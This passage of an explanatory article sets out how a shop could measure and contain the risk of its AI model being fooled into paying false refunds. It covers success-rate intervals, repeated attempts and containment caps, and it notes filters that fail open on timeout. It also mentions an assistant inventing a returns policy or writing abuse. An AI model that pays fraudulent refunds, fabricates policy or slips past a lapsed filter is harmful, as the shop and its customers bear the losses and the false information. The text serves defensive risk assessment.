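Here p is 0.02, n is 300 (each claim counts as one trial, however many attempts it took) and z is 1.96, the standard value for a 95% interval.

With 20 false claims a day, the shop's estimated loss falls from as much as €900 a day to about €20, or between €9 and €43 at the ends of the interval. The old figure was probably for harmful text from another model, so the new one is the shop's first real estimate of this risk, and the 88-point difference doesn't show that the assistant has become safer by that amount since 2023.

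Much of the entry stays the same after the test, including who the likely attacker is, how often customers lie, and the most a single refund can cost. If the 2023 paper can be found, it still shows that an attack of its kind once worked on some model. The shop should keep the old line in the entry's history so that nobody copies the 90% figure back in from another document.

The 2% is also an average over different kinds of claim, and NIST recommends looking at individual tasks as well as the total. Suppose all six successes were among 30 claims about parcels with no courier delivery scan. The eligibility check had no record that contradicted the customer, so it let the refund through. The success rate for these 30 claims is 20%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 37%. For the other 270, the observed rate is zero and the true rate is probably no higher than about 1%. If customers learn that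 claims about unscanned parcels get paid, they will make more of them, and the overall rate could climb from 2% towards 20% without any change to the assistant.

Persistence could raise the rate as well. The five tries cover one hour, but the attacker in the shop's threat model has a few dozen. If every claim were equally likely to succeed and the tries were independent, 36 tries would bring the rate to:

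1 − 0.98^(36/5) ≈ 14%

The corresponding interval is about 6% to 27%. If the outcome depends entirely on the delivery scan, the rate would stay at 2% however many further tries were made. The shop could find out by giving the testers 36 tries on a sample of the claims.

The entry expires on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the snapshot or the shop changes a listed defence. Three months is arbitrary, but short enough that the same owner will probably still be there. If nobody has repeated the test when the entry expires, it becomes stale and the 2% no longer counts. Until someone does, the shop should plan as if every false claim will succeed, which would cost up to €1,000 a day.

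### If the model will be fooled anyway

Deployers could arguably skip most of this measurement. The 2026 OWASP list, as Invicti quotes it, tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, calls in OWASP's announcement of the new edition for enforceable controls on what AI systems "can access, decide and do".

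*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC argues that language models are "inherently confusable". It advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

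This approach, often called containment, works very well for some of the shop's risks. The order tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, so even someone who fools the assistant completely can't use the tool to read another customer's address. The shop only has to test that the restriction works, which is much easier than measuring how often an attack succeeds.

Containment can also cap total losses. The €50 cap limits the size of each refund, but not the number of refunds. If the shop also stopped the assistant from paying out more than €1,000 a day, it would know its maximum daily loss even if an attack spread online overnight. Once the assistant reached that limit, honest customers would have to wait for an employee.

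Success rates still matter mainly because of costs like these. Suppose the assistant pays 400 refunds a day, and an employee could check each one at a cost of €1. At the old success rate of 90%, the shop would have hired people to do the checks, since spending €400 a day would prevent €900 of losses. At 2%, the checks would cost twenty times as much as they saved. Even at 27%, the top of the estimate for a customer with 36 tries, the losses would be only €270 a day, less than the cost of the checks.

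A narrower check looks better. If 40 of the 400 refunds concern parcels without a delivery scan, checking only those would cost €40 a day. That is twice the present loss of about €20, but much less than the €200 the shop could lose if customers concentrated on such claims. In both cases a rough rate is enough, but it has to come from the shop's own product.

The shop also needs rates to choose between two suppliers, decide whether a new filter stops enough fraud to justify the honest customers it blocks, and judge whether it can safely raise the cap. Raising the cap to €200 would increase the expected loss from €20 to €80 a day, or more if the larger sum attracted more fraud.

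Containment does little to prevent harm from what the assistant writes. If it invents a returns policy or writes abuse under the shop's logo, the harm occurs when the customer reads it, however restricted the assistant's tools are. The shop therefore has to measure how often this happens and decide whether it can accept the rate.

Controls can go out of date too. For example, someone raises the cap for a holiday sale and forgets to lower it, or connects a new tool with access to every customer's orders. A deployer that relies on containment can leave the success-rate fields mostly empty, but it still needs to record the defences, owner and review date.

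### How reviews go wrong

The easiest way to complete a review is to change the date without rechecking the entry, and an auditor who looks only for overdue entries won't notice. The shop could make this harder by requiring a test result, or a written reason for not testing, before a review date can be changed. A reason such as "same snapshot, same defences, no incidents" may be good enough, and the next owner can check whether it was true.

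Deployers may also report a test they never ran as a pass. Respan advises labelling skipped categories as untested, and sorting tests in advance by the access they need. A tester with only a chat window can try false refund claims, but can't tell whether someone has tampered with the data behind the assistant. If the tester then reports "no severe issues found", readers may assume both were tested.

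A third mistake is to test the bare model instead of the product. The shop would have learned very little that way, because its weakness was a gap in the delivery records that the eligibility check relies on. A good benchmark score has the same limitation. Maple and colleagues' benchmark excludes tools, multi-turn conversations and system-prompt extraction, so it doesn't cover an assistant that holds conversations and issues refunds.

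A filter that fails open, as NVIDIA's do, can stop working without anyone noticing. NVIDIA's software also lets a message through after a timeout, so a detector that is too slow on a busy day gives no more protection than one that is switched off. The software checks the configuration at startup and rejects a threshold of zero or less, but this check can't show whether a valid threshold suits today's attacks.

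NVIDIA advises deployers to monitor the detector and to combine it with checks that don't depend on an outside service. The shop could also send a known gibberish suffix through the live system every hour and alert an engineer if the filter fails to flag it. During a re-test, the shop should log the filter's verdict on every message. If the verdicts are missing, the filter was down and the shop has tested the assistant without it.
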